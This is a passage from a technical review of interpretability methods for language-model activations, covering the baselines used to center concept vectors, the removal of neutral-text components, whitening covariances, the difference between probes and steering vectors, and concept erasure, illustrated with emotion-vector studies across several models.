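| Stories for many emotions: (100, 5, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −4) | −1 |

Subtracting the average of a general corpus leaves the story style in both the "happy" and "angry" vectors. Subtracting the average of neutral stories removes the style but leaves emotional intensity. Subtracting the average over sibling concepts, here stories about many emotions, removes the intensity too. It also makes the "happy" vector twice as long as the "angry" one, because the list of emotions in this example has more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

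For single words, a popular choice is the average activation over 100 unrelated words. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method in 2025, along with the "Tell me about" prompt, and read the activations at the end of the prompt. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) reused the word list in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, but read the activation at the word itself, because in early layers the word's meaning has not yet reached later tokens.

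Subtracting the average of a list of common nouns removes what words in general share and keeps everything else that distinguishes the target. For "San Francisco", the result contains the city, but presumably also the fact that it is a name. Likewise, the result for "angry" contains whatever all emotion words share, as well as what is specific to anger.

Wybitul and colleagues searched for images whose activations in Gemma 3 4B aligned with the vector for a word, so they needed a second average to subtract from the image activations. They used the average activation on a plain gray picture. The method worked well enough that another model, given the category, recognized more than half of the animals in images made from layer 1. But a gray picture lacks most of what an average image contains, so features common to most pictures, such as edges, would remain after the subtraction.

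For concrete nouns, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used Lindsey's words but subtracted the average over a list of only 50. For abstract concepts, it used the difference between 20 positive and 20 negative sentences. Its "trumpets" vector is therefore measured relative to an average noun, and its "betrayal" vector relative to a contrasting idea.

The shorter list probably made little difference. Suppose a researcher averages k texts per concept and subtracts the average of n separate reference texts, and the concepts have no effect on the activations. If all texts vary independently and equally, the resulting vectors still share the sampling error of the reference average, and the expected cosine between any two is about k/(k + n). With one prompt per word, this is 0.01 for 100 baseline words and 0.02 for 50. With ten texts per concept and ten reference texts,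 it is 0.5, which is enough to make unrelated vectors look alike.

### Sibling means

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. Other papers do this slightly differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* subtracts the mean of the class means, so that a class with many examples does not pull the average towards itself. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, subtract from each of eight emotions the mean of the other seven, which gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of all eight and changes only the vector's length. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026), which uses older word vectors, projects out the mean emotion vector and describes what it removes as "generic emotionality".

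When the average of a family of concepts is subtracted from each one, the choice of concepts sets the zero point. Hollowell (2026) repeated the emotion study in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found 93 of the 171 emotions on the unpleasant side of the main axis, and traced the imbalance to the word list rather than the model. Adding thirty more cheerful words to the list would shift every vector in the family, including the one for "angry", even though nothing about anger would have changed.

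Subtracting a sibling mean also forces some cosines to be negative. The centered vectors sum to zero, so if all n have equal length, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1). For two emotions, the cosine is always −1. A negative cosine between "happy" and "sad" is therefore weak evidence that a model treats them as opposites, unless it is clearly more negative than the average across pairs.

The choice of average matters for a disagreement about small models. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reported that subtracting a mean did not organize emotions by pleasantness in any model tested. No pair of opposites had a negative cosine, and the lowest cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.322, in SmolLM2. Jeong presented the procedure as Anthropic's but subtracted the average over neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted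 the average over emotions. With a neutral average, every vector keeps whatever distinguishes emotional from unemotional text, which raises all the cosines.

The 20 emotion vectors from SmolLM2 had an average pairwise cosine of 0.357. If "happy" and "sad" are about as similar to the rest as the other emotions are, we estimate that subtracting the sibling mean, the average of all 20, would change their cosine from 0.322 to about −0.11, compared with −0.05 for the average pair. So their positive cosine came from the choice of average, though Jeong was right that the two contrast only weakly in this model.

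Jeong also compared the emotion vectors with a baseline of 0.808, the average cosine for neutral sentences, and took the gap to confirm structure specific to emotion. The baseline appears to use uncentered activations. Subtracting any suitable average lowers cosines, whether or not the texts differ in emotion, so a fairer baseline would also subtract the neutral average from the neutral sentences. By the formula above, ten stories per emotion and ten neutral stories would give an average cosine of about 0.5 even with no emotional content, which is within the range of 0.357 to 0.633 for models that generated their own stories.

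A later paper, Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), used a sibling mean instead. In each of twelve models, Jeong subtracted the average of 21 categories, including "neutral", from each category. Jeong also measured the similarity between every pair of emotions in each model and correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high among five of the six model families, from 0.74 to 0.92.

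Jeong chose the layer in each model with the lowest average cosine among the centered vectors. This is a poor measure of separation after sibling centering, because centered vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −0.05 however they are arranged. The paper also reports that varying eight implementation choices together, including centering, reduced agreement between two extractions from the same model to 0.02–0.03. The other seven choices include the layer, the prompts and the token position, so this result does not show how much of the reduction was due to centering.

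### When siblings share part of the concept

The sibling mean works best if what the concepts share is irrelevant to each of them. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) ran recordings of angry, happy, sad and surprised speech through Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and subtracted the average for neutral recordings by the same speakers instead of the sibling mean. In one of the layers used for steering, the "angry" and "happy" vectors had a cosine of 0.69. When Kuli steered towards anger, a separate classifier gave the resulting speech a higher average probability of being happy (0.33) than angry (0.18).

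Kuli then computed the main direction the four vectors share and removed half or all of each vector's component along it. Kuli rescaled every vector to the same length before use. The table gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to the requested emotion over 240 sentences.

| Requested emotion | Shared part kept | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
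| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Surprised | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |

Removing half of the shared component improved the "angry" vector and made the speech easier to transcribe. When all of it was removed, the "angry" vector stopped producing anger, even though the cosine between "angry" and "happy" fell from 0.69 to −0.56, a much clearer separation. Perhaps anger, happiness and surprise all involve an energetic delivery, and angry speech doesn't sound angry without it. The "surprised" vector got worse even with half removed, so no single amount was best for every emotion.

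Subtracting a sibling mean takes the same vector away from every emotion, whereas Kuli's projection removes a share of each emotion's own component. Still, the result is a reason not to choose an average by how well it separates the vectors. What anger and happiness share gets in the way of telling them apart, but some of it may be essential for making a model sound angry when it would otherwise sound neutral.

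### Removing the main directions of neutral text

Centering does not reduce how much ordinary text varies along a direction, so directions with high variation can still add noise to a vector's scores. Suppose an "angry" vector has a component of 3 along anger and a stray component of 0.5 along an unrelated direction. If angry text raises the anger coordinate by 2, it adds 6 to the score. If the unrelated coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 among ordinary tokens, the stray component adds fluctuations of about 25. Removing the stray component would eliminate those fluctuations without changing the 6 points from anger.

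Jorgensen and colleagues say their method grew out of 2018 work by Mu and Viswanath, who improved older word vectors by subtracting the mean and then removing the strongest remaining directions. Those directions came from the word vectors themselves, so they could include one that separates important groups of words.

Sofroniew and colleagues took the directions from a different source. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the top principal components that together explained 50% of the variance, and projected these out of each emotion vector:

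v′ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the chosen components, written as perpendicular unit vectors. If the transcripts do not vary in emotion, emotion should not be among their main components, and the projection should leave it mostly unchanged.

Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the step because activity along their vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They found that it reduced fluctuations from token to token, but their qualitative results were the same without it. They also thought the cleaned vectors probably still had some confounds from the training stories.

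### How much the replications depend on the cleanup

The neutral transcripts were never published, so Hollowell used the published prompt to generate 500 new neutral dialogues. Hollowell also had Claude write 205,200 new stories, and applied the whole procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The main test was whether the first two principal components of the 171 vectors match human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or agitated it is).

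On the cleaned vectors the correlations were 0.720 for valence and 0.668 for arousal, close to the 0.81 and 0.66 for Claude given how few emotions had ratings. On the raw vectors they were 0.681 and 0.619. The cleanup had removed 18% of the vectors' variance, so it was not a trivial edit, but Hollowell would have reached much the same conclusions without it. (Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appears as a separate component only in late layers and only with the full list of emotions.)

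*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) found valence correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 in six Gemma 2 models of different sizes, again after cleanup. Each model had its own set of neutral components. Hollowell suggests that these components mostly reflect word frequency, text length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain.

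*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) is a replication with much less data that reached similar conclusions about valence. It used nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. The method, as described, does not subtract the mean over emotions before the projection. That should not affect the valence result, which is based on principal components.

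The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. In both models tested, it stayed at or below 0.21 with stories by Apertus and rose above 0.4 with stories by Gemma. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues about arousal. But each writer also supplied its own 40 neutral stories for the cleanup, so the cleanup could also explain the difference. Repeating the analysis with one neutral set for both collections would separate the two explanations.

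All these replications either found similar results with the raw and cleaned vectors or published no comparison. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which applied the cleanup to 23 emotions using 250 neutral stories, also doesn't compare the two. With the cleaned vectors, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average on new stories, compared with 12 for guessing, but the raw vectors might have done as well.

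Khan and colleagues did make the comparison throughout, on two small Qwen2.5 models, and the cleanup mattered a great deal in both. They took their emotion vectors from Reddit comments labeled by emotion and their neutral components from 12,810 neutral comments. To test the connection with sentiment, they averaged the vectors for four pleasant emotions, subtracted the average for four unpleasant ones, and called the result a valence direction. The last three rows of the table use tweets.

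| Measure | 0.5B raw | 0.5B cleaned | 3B raw | 3B cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for emotions in new comments | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with a sentiment direction | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Effect of steering with valence | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of a trained sentiment probe | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The steering effect is the change in how strongly the model favors the answer "positive" over "negative". The raw vector had a smaller effect than the best of 50 random directions, and the cleaned vector had a larger effect than that best direction.

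In these models the cleanup amounted to deleting one direction, because a single component explained more than 99% of the variance in neutral comments at the layers that Khan and colleagues selected. That component may measure text length, since they averaged over all the tokens of a comment, including any with massive activations. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell began averaging at the 50th token, which would have excluded such tokens. That could explain why the cleanup changed so little in Gemma, and leaving out the first token in Qwen2.5 would be an easy test.

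The cleanup did not improve the trained probe, probably because training can already achieve the same effect. The probe learns a weight for each of the text's scores on the eight emotion vectors. If one stray direction affects all eight scores, training can find weights that cancel its contributions. The cleanup should help most when someone uses a vector as it is, either to score individual texts or to steer.

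### Offsets in the texts being scored

Centering a vector does not center the activations to which a researcher applies it. The score of an activation b + x on a vector v is v·b + v·x. The first term is a constant that differs from one vector to the next, so one emotion can outscore another on every text. (An edit that sets a score to zero runs into the same constant.)

Hollowell encountered this problem in a test with 12 short scenarios, each written to suggest one emotion. The intended emotion did not score highest in any of them. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score over the scenarios, the intended emotion was among the top 15 in all 12. This is only suggestive, because the top 15 is a looser standard than first place and Hollowell introduced the correction only after the original test had failed. But it agrees with the algebra, and it means that comparing scores across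 vectors also requires subtracting each vector's average score over the kind of text being scored.

Cleaning didn't remove every confound from Gemma's vectors either. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token on which each cleaned vector was most active. For 90 of the 171 emotions (53%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens somewhat more often, 66% of the time. The passages around the emotion vectors' peaks were usually emotional, but a patent for a combustion engine was among the top results for both "desperate" and "surprised".

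### When the cleanup deletes part of the concept

The projection removes the part of a concept vector that lies in the span of the neutral components. If the vector makes an angle θ with that span, it keeps sin²θ of its squared length, which is half at 45 degrees.

The risk seems moderate for emotions, since researchers can screen the neutral text for emotional content. It would be larger for concepts such as formality or technical detail. Ordinary text varies a lot in both, so they may well be among its main components. If the neutral text ranged from casual chat to legal prose, removing its main components would delete much of a formality vector. The neutral set has to be neutral with respect to the concept being studied, and ordinary or bland text may not be.

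Hollowell's first study may show such a loss. As a control, Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Cleaning raised their correlation with valence from 0.378 to 0.479 but lowered their correlation with arousal from 0.282 to 0.179. Perhaps the neutral dialogues varied in how lively they were. The drop could also be an artifact, because the test measures arousal only in the second principal component, and cleaning may have moved some of it to another component.

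In Khan and colleagues' experiments, removing the whole space of raw emotion vectors from the 3B model lowered its accuracy on tweets by 9.67 percentage points, while removing the cleaned space lowered it by 7.00. This gap doesn't show that the deleted direction carried sentiment, because removing the raw space also changed the activations about twice as much. When the researchers matched the size of the changes to those from removing random directions, removing the raw and cleaned spaces lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 1.10 and 1.19 points more than removing the random ones.

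The 50% threshold does not prevent the projection from removing part of the concept, because it is based only on the variance of the neutral text. In Qwen2.5 it selects one direction, as would any threshold from 30% to 70%. In a model whose variance is spread more evenly, it could select dozens. The share of each vector's squared length that the projection removes is more informative and easy to report. A researcher can also steer with only the removed part of an anger vector. If adding it makes the model's text angrier, the projection has removed some of the concept.

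## Whitening: which covariance to use

The cleanup step in the emotion studies deleted the directions along which neutral text varies most. Whitening instead rescales every direction, dividing by the spread of the reference data along it, so it deletes nothing and needs no cutoff. But it also stretches the directions along which the reference data barely varies, and those directions differ between corpora.

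### The whitening matrix

The covariance matrix Σ of a set of activations is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, where x is an activation and μ is the mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. A whitening matrix W is any matrix that turns this covariance into the identity, so that every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates have no correlations:

WΣWᵀ = I

Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, derives W by supposing that the real activations come from multiplying imaginary, already white vectors by a matrix A. The activations then have covariance AAᵀ, so a researcher can factor Σ into AAᵀ and take W = A⁻¹. Many choices of A are possible. A popular one gives W = Σ^(−1/2), which the erasure method LEACE uses. The others give a W that differs from this one only by a rotation, which does not change the angles between vectors.

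The cosine of two whitened vectors is

cos(Wu, Wv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / (√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

because WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the general rule. Applying any invertible matrix D and then taking an ordinary cosine is the same as leaving the vectors where they are and replacing the inner product uᵀv with uᵀGv, where G = DᵀD. Whitening is the case G = Σ⁻¹. It adds no information to the activations and only changes how we measure lengths and angles between them.

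### The discriminant direction

Suppose a researcher wants a probe w that separates two classes whose means differ by δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The average scores of the classes differ by w·δ, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. Linear discriminant analysis picks the w that maximizes

(w·δ)² / wᵀΣw

Substituting a = Σ^(1/2)w turns this into (a·Σ^(−1/2)δ)² / |a|², which is largest when a is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)δ. The best probe is therefore

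w = Σ⁻¹δ

Whitening everything and using the plain difference in means gives the same probe, since (Wδ)·(Wx) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x.

Here Σ is the pooled within-class covariance, which measures how far examples spread around the mean of their own class. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the discriminant direction equals the plain difference δ if both classes have the same spherical spread. A weaker condition is enough, since the two directions match if and only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ keeps it on the same line. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this happens when all coordinates in which the classes differ have the same variance.

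### Two corpora with opposite effects

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the deceptive texts were all about money, and subtracting a general corpus left a mean difference δ of 3 in topic and 2 in deception. If the covariance Σ comes from a second corpus in which topic and deception are uncorrelated, computing Σ⁻¹δ divides each coordinate of δ by its variance in that corpus.

| Source of the covariance | Variance in topic and concept | Resulting direction | Cosine with the concept axis |
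|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain difference) | – | (3, 2) | 0.55 |
| Corpus on many topics | (9, 1) | (0.33, 2) | 0.99 |
| Corpus on one topic | (0.25, 1) | (12, 2) | 0.16 |

With the varied corpus, an honest text about finance scores 1 and a deceptive text about something else scores 4, which is the right order. The plain difference gave 9 and 4. With the single-topic corpus, the scores are 36 and 4, so whitening has amplified the confound it was supposed to suppress. Topic has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in that corpus, so a difference of 3 counts as six standard deviations.

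In this two-coordinate case, whitening helps only if the corpus varies more in the confound than in the concept. A broad corpus may not meet this condition either. If the concept were formality, ordinary text might have a variance of 9 in the concept and 1 in the confound. Whitening would then give (3, 0.22), with a cosine of 0.07.

### General text or task data

General text is an attractive source for the covariance because it is plentiful and resembles the text a deployed probe will run on. Khan and colleagues' cleanup improved results, which is evidence for suppressing the high-variance directions of general text. However, their cleanup deletes directions, which is cruder than rescaling them as whitening does. Massive activations distort whitening as well as standardization, so it is safer to compute the covariance without the affected tokens.

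Some papers average xxᵀ without subtracting the mean first. A large common offset then counts as variance, so whitening also shrinks components along the offset's direction. This may be useful, but it mixes centering with whitening and makes it hard to tell which one had an effect.

The discriminant formula calls for the labeled task data, which guarantees the best linear separation if the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance, but only on data like the sample. If every deceptive example concerns money and every honest one concerns cooking, topic barely varies within either class, and the within-class covariance resembles that of the single-topic corpus. The discriminant direction will then consist mostly of topic. That direction is the best way to separate these two samples, and nothing in them distinguishes topic from deception.

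Using the covariance of all the task examples doesn't avoid the problem. That matrix equals the within-class covariance plus a multiple of δδᵀ, so multiplying δ by its inverse gives a shorter vector in the same direction as using the inverse of the within-class covariance. Taking δ from the task data and Σ from broader text would help reduce the influence of topic, provided the broader text varies more in topic than in deception.

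### The vocabulary and the causal inner product

A third source uses no running text. A language model takes the dot product λ·γ of its final activation λ with a fixed vector γ for each token in its vocabulary, and a larger dot product makes the token more probable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from the observation that these probabilities do not determine an inner product. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the angles between vectors. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no direct reason to prefer one set of angles over another.

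They therefore add a principle: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be orthogonal. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call an inner product with this property causal. To find one, they assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they prove that if the columns of a matrix G are the vectors of enough such concepts, then

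GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D

for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. The theorem leaves one free number per dimension. They had no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives the inner product uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v. This is whitening by the vocabulary.

Drawing words uniformly from the vocabulary is a deliberate choice of reference distribution. In natural text, French passages might mention men more often than women, and the covariance would then include that correlation between language and gender. Uniform sampling avoids this by giving a rare word fragment the same weight as "the", which is strange for most other purposes. The theory also covers only the last layer, but most probes and steering vectors use earlier layers.

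In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The ordinary inner product also did fairly well, though the vector for word frequency overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

However, near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined later work that extended this geometry to categories and hierarchies of concepts. They found that random, untrained vocabulary vectors show the same structure after whitening. We should expect this because two random directions in a whitened space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any two unrelated directions look orthogonal.

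Park and colleagues found clusters of related concepts that were not orthogonal, such as the ten involving verbs. But some of that overlap would appear even with random vectors. If a, b and c are independent random vectors of equal length, the cosine between b − a and c − a is about 0.5. The concepts that turn "accept" into "accepts" and "accept" into "accepted" share their starting words, so they should overlap whether or not the model has learned any grammar. Comparing concepts with no words in common would be a better test.

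### A choice of coordinates

Cain argues that whitening is a convention for choosing coordinates. Multiplying a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by D⁻¹ can change the angles between activations without changing the function the network computes, so the function doesn't determine those angles. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, such a change altered the cosine between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average and left every prediction the same. In an image classifier, a stronger distortion changed the nearest neighbor of about 37% of the activations, again with identical predictions.

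Whitening solves one part of this problem, the dependence on arbitrary coordinates. When every activation x becomes Dx, the covariance Σ becomes DΣDᵀ, and uᵀΣ⁻¹v doesn't change. Two researchers who use different coordinates will therefore agree on every whitened cosine if they use the same corpus. They can still disagree if they use different corpora, even in the same coordinates, because Σ is estimated from the corpus.

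The freedom to change coordinates differs between parts of a transformer. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, a matching change to the queries can offset any invertible change to the keys. Cosines between keys can therefore change while the model still computes the same function, yet some published methods rely on them. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces this freedom but does not remove it. These changes to keys and queries do not affect the residual stream.

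Normalization is another reason the residual stream has less freedom than Cain's networks. Many transformers divide the activation by a measure of its ordinary length before each block, so an arbitrary stretch would change the result. Rotations preserve length, so they don't cause this problem. Ordinary length therefore has some significance in the residual stream, but equal angles don't necessarily correspond to equal differences in meaning. Cain tested only small networks without normalization or residual connections, and lists both among the open questions.

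Another argument against whitening comes from training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient descent can favor solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective does not require it. That would explain the LLaMA-2 result but not the Gemma one. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model is a fact about that model, but they ask anyone who generalizes from it to show that it is stable across training runs.

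### What could justify one covariance

Even if no covariance is the true one, a researcher can justify a choice by its results. A useful control keeps the covariance's eigenvalues, which determine how strongly whitening rescales, and randomizes its eigenvectors, which determine the directions it rescales along. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran this control in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, where they tried to carry concept directions from one language to another. They whitened each language by the covariance of its own vocabulary vectors, then looked for the best rotation between the two spaces. Across 68 combinations of models and language pairs, whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and whitening with random eigenvectors beat it 51.0% of the time.

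They conclude that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions and not from the particular directions in the covariance. But it is unclear whether there was any benefit, since both versions won only about half the time and improved the average cosine by only about 0.001. They also added 0.1 to every eigenvalue for stability, which would have left very little whitening to test if most of the eigenvalues are far smaller than 0.1.

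The test may also have used the inverse of the correct matrix. In the causal theory, whitening multiplies vocabulary vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so activations must be multiplied by the inverse, Cov(γ)^(1/2), to keep the model's probabilities the same. Acharya and colleagues used Cov(γ)^(−1/2). They describe the concept vectors as differences between activations in the main text, but as coming from the vocabulary matrix in an appendix. If the main text is right, the experiment provides little evidence about the causal inner product.

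For a probe, the discriminant derivation justifies using a covariance that describes how activations vary, apart from the concept, in the data the probe will run on. A probe for banking chats may therefore need a different covariance from a probe for code, and neither choice is evidence about the model's true geometry.

### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for a layer with 4,000 coordinates has about eight million distinct entries. With 4,000 examples or fewer, some directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero and the matrix has no inverse. More examples make the matrix invertible, but the estimated variances are still distorted. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, estimates from 8,000 independent examples will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Σ⁻¹ will then give some directions 34 times the weight of others because of sampling error alone.

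Errors in the estimated mean difference are a separate problem, which remains even when Σ is known exactly. Suppose the classes differ by two standard deviations in only one direction, and there are 100 examples of each. After whitening, the estimated difference has a sampling error of about 0.14 in each direction. Each error is small, but across 4,000 dimensions they combine into a vector of length 8.9, compared with 2 for the real difference. The resulting probe would separate new examples by only about 0.44 standard deviations. This may partly explain why probe weights agreed less than differences in means did in the split-half test on English text.

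The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with Σ + λI, so that a direction with variance σ² gets the weight 1/(σ² + λ). Setting λ = 0 gives full whitening, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in means. In the two-corpus example, setting λ = 1 raises the cosine for the single-topic corpus from 0.16 to 0.38 and lowers the cosine for the varied corpus only from 0.99 to 0.96. Shrinkage therefore reduces the harm from a narrow corpus and does little harm with a varied one, though 0.38 is still worse than not whitening at all.

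A conceptual drawback of shrinkage is that whitened cosines again depend on the original coordinates, because the term λI treats all directions in those coordinates as equal. Yao and colleagues make the same point about trained probes. When training penalizes the length of the weights, only rotations and shifts leave the results unchanged.

These problems affect the three sources to different degrees. General text can supply millions of tokens, although neighboring tokens are not independent. Task data often has a few hundred examples, far too few to estimate a covariance without shrinkage. The vocabulary is a complete list, so its covariance has no sampling error, but its eigenvalues can still be very unequal. In the models that Acharya and colleagues examined, the largest eigenvalue was between 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest, and inverting the matrix magnifies errors in the lowest-variance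 direction by that factor relative to the highest-variance one. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes the vocabulary matrices of two LLaMA-2 chat models as well conditioned, but its plot of singular values leaves out the lowest and highest 1%, and the lowest values matter most for an inverse.

Feucht suggests treating tiny eigenvalues as zero, arguing that variation along the corresponding directions is negligible. This is risky if concepts lie along those directions, as language identity did in some of the models Holmström and colleagues studied.

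Acharya and colleagues argue that this pattern is general. They ranked directions from highest to lowest variance across the vocabulary vectors, then measured how much of the total variance the top directions had to include to cover half of a concept vector's squared length. The average over 17 models was 93%, compared with 76% for random directions, so the concepts lay mostly in low-variance directions. The two Llama 3.2 models and OLMoE did not show this gap. The gap could also be an artifact of subtracting paired words, which can cancel the high-variance components that the words share. To check this, the researchers trained probes, which involve no subtraction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 on an index where negative values indicate low-variance directions, but random directions scored −0.175, so the check adds little.

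### Reading a concept and changing it

The best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a model stores c + t in one coordinate and t in another, where c is the concept and t is the topic. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves c. If the two classes have the same average topic, their means differ only along (1, 0).

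Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the concept by 1 and leaves the topic alone, which is what a steering vector should do. Adding the probe direction (1, −1) raises the concept by 2 but also lowers the topic by 1. However, (1, 0) is a poor probe because its output is c + t, which mixes the concept with the topic. The discriminant formula turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), and for steering we would want to undo that step.

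Estimation errors make the gap larger. Suppose a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the classes don't truly differ along it. With 100 examples of each class, the estimated difference is off by about 0.0014, and dividing by the variance turns this into a weight of 14. This weight is harmless in a probe because it multiplies a coordinate that hardly varies, changing the scores by about 0.14. A steering vector with the same entry shifts the activation 14 units along a direction in which ordinary text varies by 0.01.

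The experiments on steering mostly agree with this. Nguyen and Leng report that in Li and colleagues' earlier work on truthfulness, directions from linear probes steered significantly worse than differences between activations. Im and Li's test on refusal had a similar result. Neither comparison isolates whitening, because a trained classifier differs from the plain difference in other ways.

Nguyen and Leng made a more direct comparison, but it is uninformative about whitening. They computed steering directions with and without the vocabulary covariance in LLaMA-2 chat models and found them nearly identical. Their method takes a weighted sum of the activation differences, and the covariance affects only the weights. The method never rescales the space or multiplies the result by an inverse covariance. Differences that already point in similar directions add up to nearly the same direction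 under almost any weights.

Reading and changing are still related. Braun studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering with the plain difference was more reliable when the two classes were well separated along it. Classes that overlap along the plain difference can still be easy for another linear probe to separate, so a highly accurate probe would not guarantee that the plain difference steers well.

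A covariance can also convert a probe into a steering vector. A discriminant probe is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the activation covariance and δ is the difference in means, so multiplying the probe by Σ recovers δ. Park and colleagues instead multiply a probe by the inverse of the vocabulary covariance. At the last layer, the difference between the vocabulary vectors for "queen" and "king" works as a probe for gender, and they convert it into an edit this way. In prompts where the next word should be "king", the edit made "queen" more likely without making "King" more likely relative to "king". The two methods give the same direction only if activations vary most where the vocabulary vectors vary least, which a researcher could check in any open model.

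In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an edit by how it changes the model's output. Their method, dual steering, starts from a linear probe. They prove that it changes the target concept with the least change to other concepts, and in their experiments it made steering more controllable and stable. A small edit v changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of about ½vᵀFv, where F is the covariance of the vocabulary vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. Of the small edits that raise the score of a probe w by a fixed amount, the one that changes these predictions least is proportional to F⁻¹w. If every token were equally likely, F would be the unweighted vocabulary covariance, and this edit would be the same as in the 2023 recipe.

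This approach makes clear sense for editing the last layer, and it uses the model's own predictions as the reference distribution. But F changes with every context. When the model is almost certain of the next word, F is close to zero in every direction, so shrinkage is especially important when inverting it.

The evidence on which directions are safe to push at earlier layers is mixed. Acharya and colleagues split concept vectors into parts along the loudest and quietest tenths of the vocabulary directions and added each part at four layers. In Gemma 2 2B, at one steering strength, the loud part raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 4.8% and the quiet part by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, Mistral 7B showed no significant difference, and in Qwen2.5-3B the quiet part did far more damage at high strength. They chose which strengths to report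 after seeing the full results, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Whitening puts more of a steering vector's length into quiet directions, which, based on this evidence, might make the vector gentler in Gemma and more disruptive in Qwen2.5.

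## Removing a concept: the zero point and the limits of the guarantee

Removing a concept from an activation means replacing the activation's coordinate along the concept's direction u, so we have to choose a new value as well as a direction and a covariance. The basic projection sets this coordinate to zero for every activation. Zero would be a neutral choice if it meant that the concept was absent, but in most models there is no reason to expect this.

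### How far zero is from ordinary text

Suppose that activations along u average 40 for ordinary inputs and 44 for inputs with the concept. Setting the coordinate to 0 moves an average ordinary activation by 40, ten times the gap between the two averages. Setting it to 40 instead leaves that activation unchanged and moves an average concept activation by only 4.

A value like 40 can easily come from the shared offset, which remains in the activations even when u is a difference in means. If the offset has length 100 and a cosine of 0.4 with u, it adds 40 to every activation's coordinate along u.

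Zeroing such a large coordinate also affects the others, because the activation is normalized before the next block. If the other coordinates of an ordinary activation have a combined length of 30, the whole activation has length 50 before the edit and 30 after it. Normalization then makes the remaining coordinates about 1.67 times as large as they would have been without the edit.

Probing the edited activations would not reveal the problem. Each edit gives all activations the same coordinate along u, so a probe would be equally unable to use that coordinate to tell the classes apart after either edit. The later layers may still respond very differently to 0 and to 40, since ordinary text never produces a coordinate near 0.

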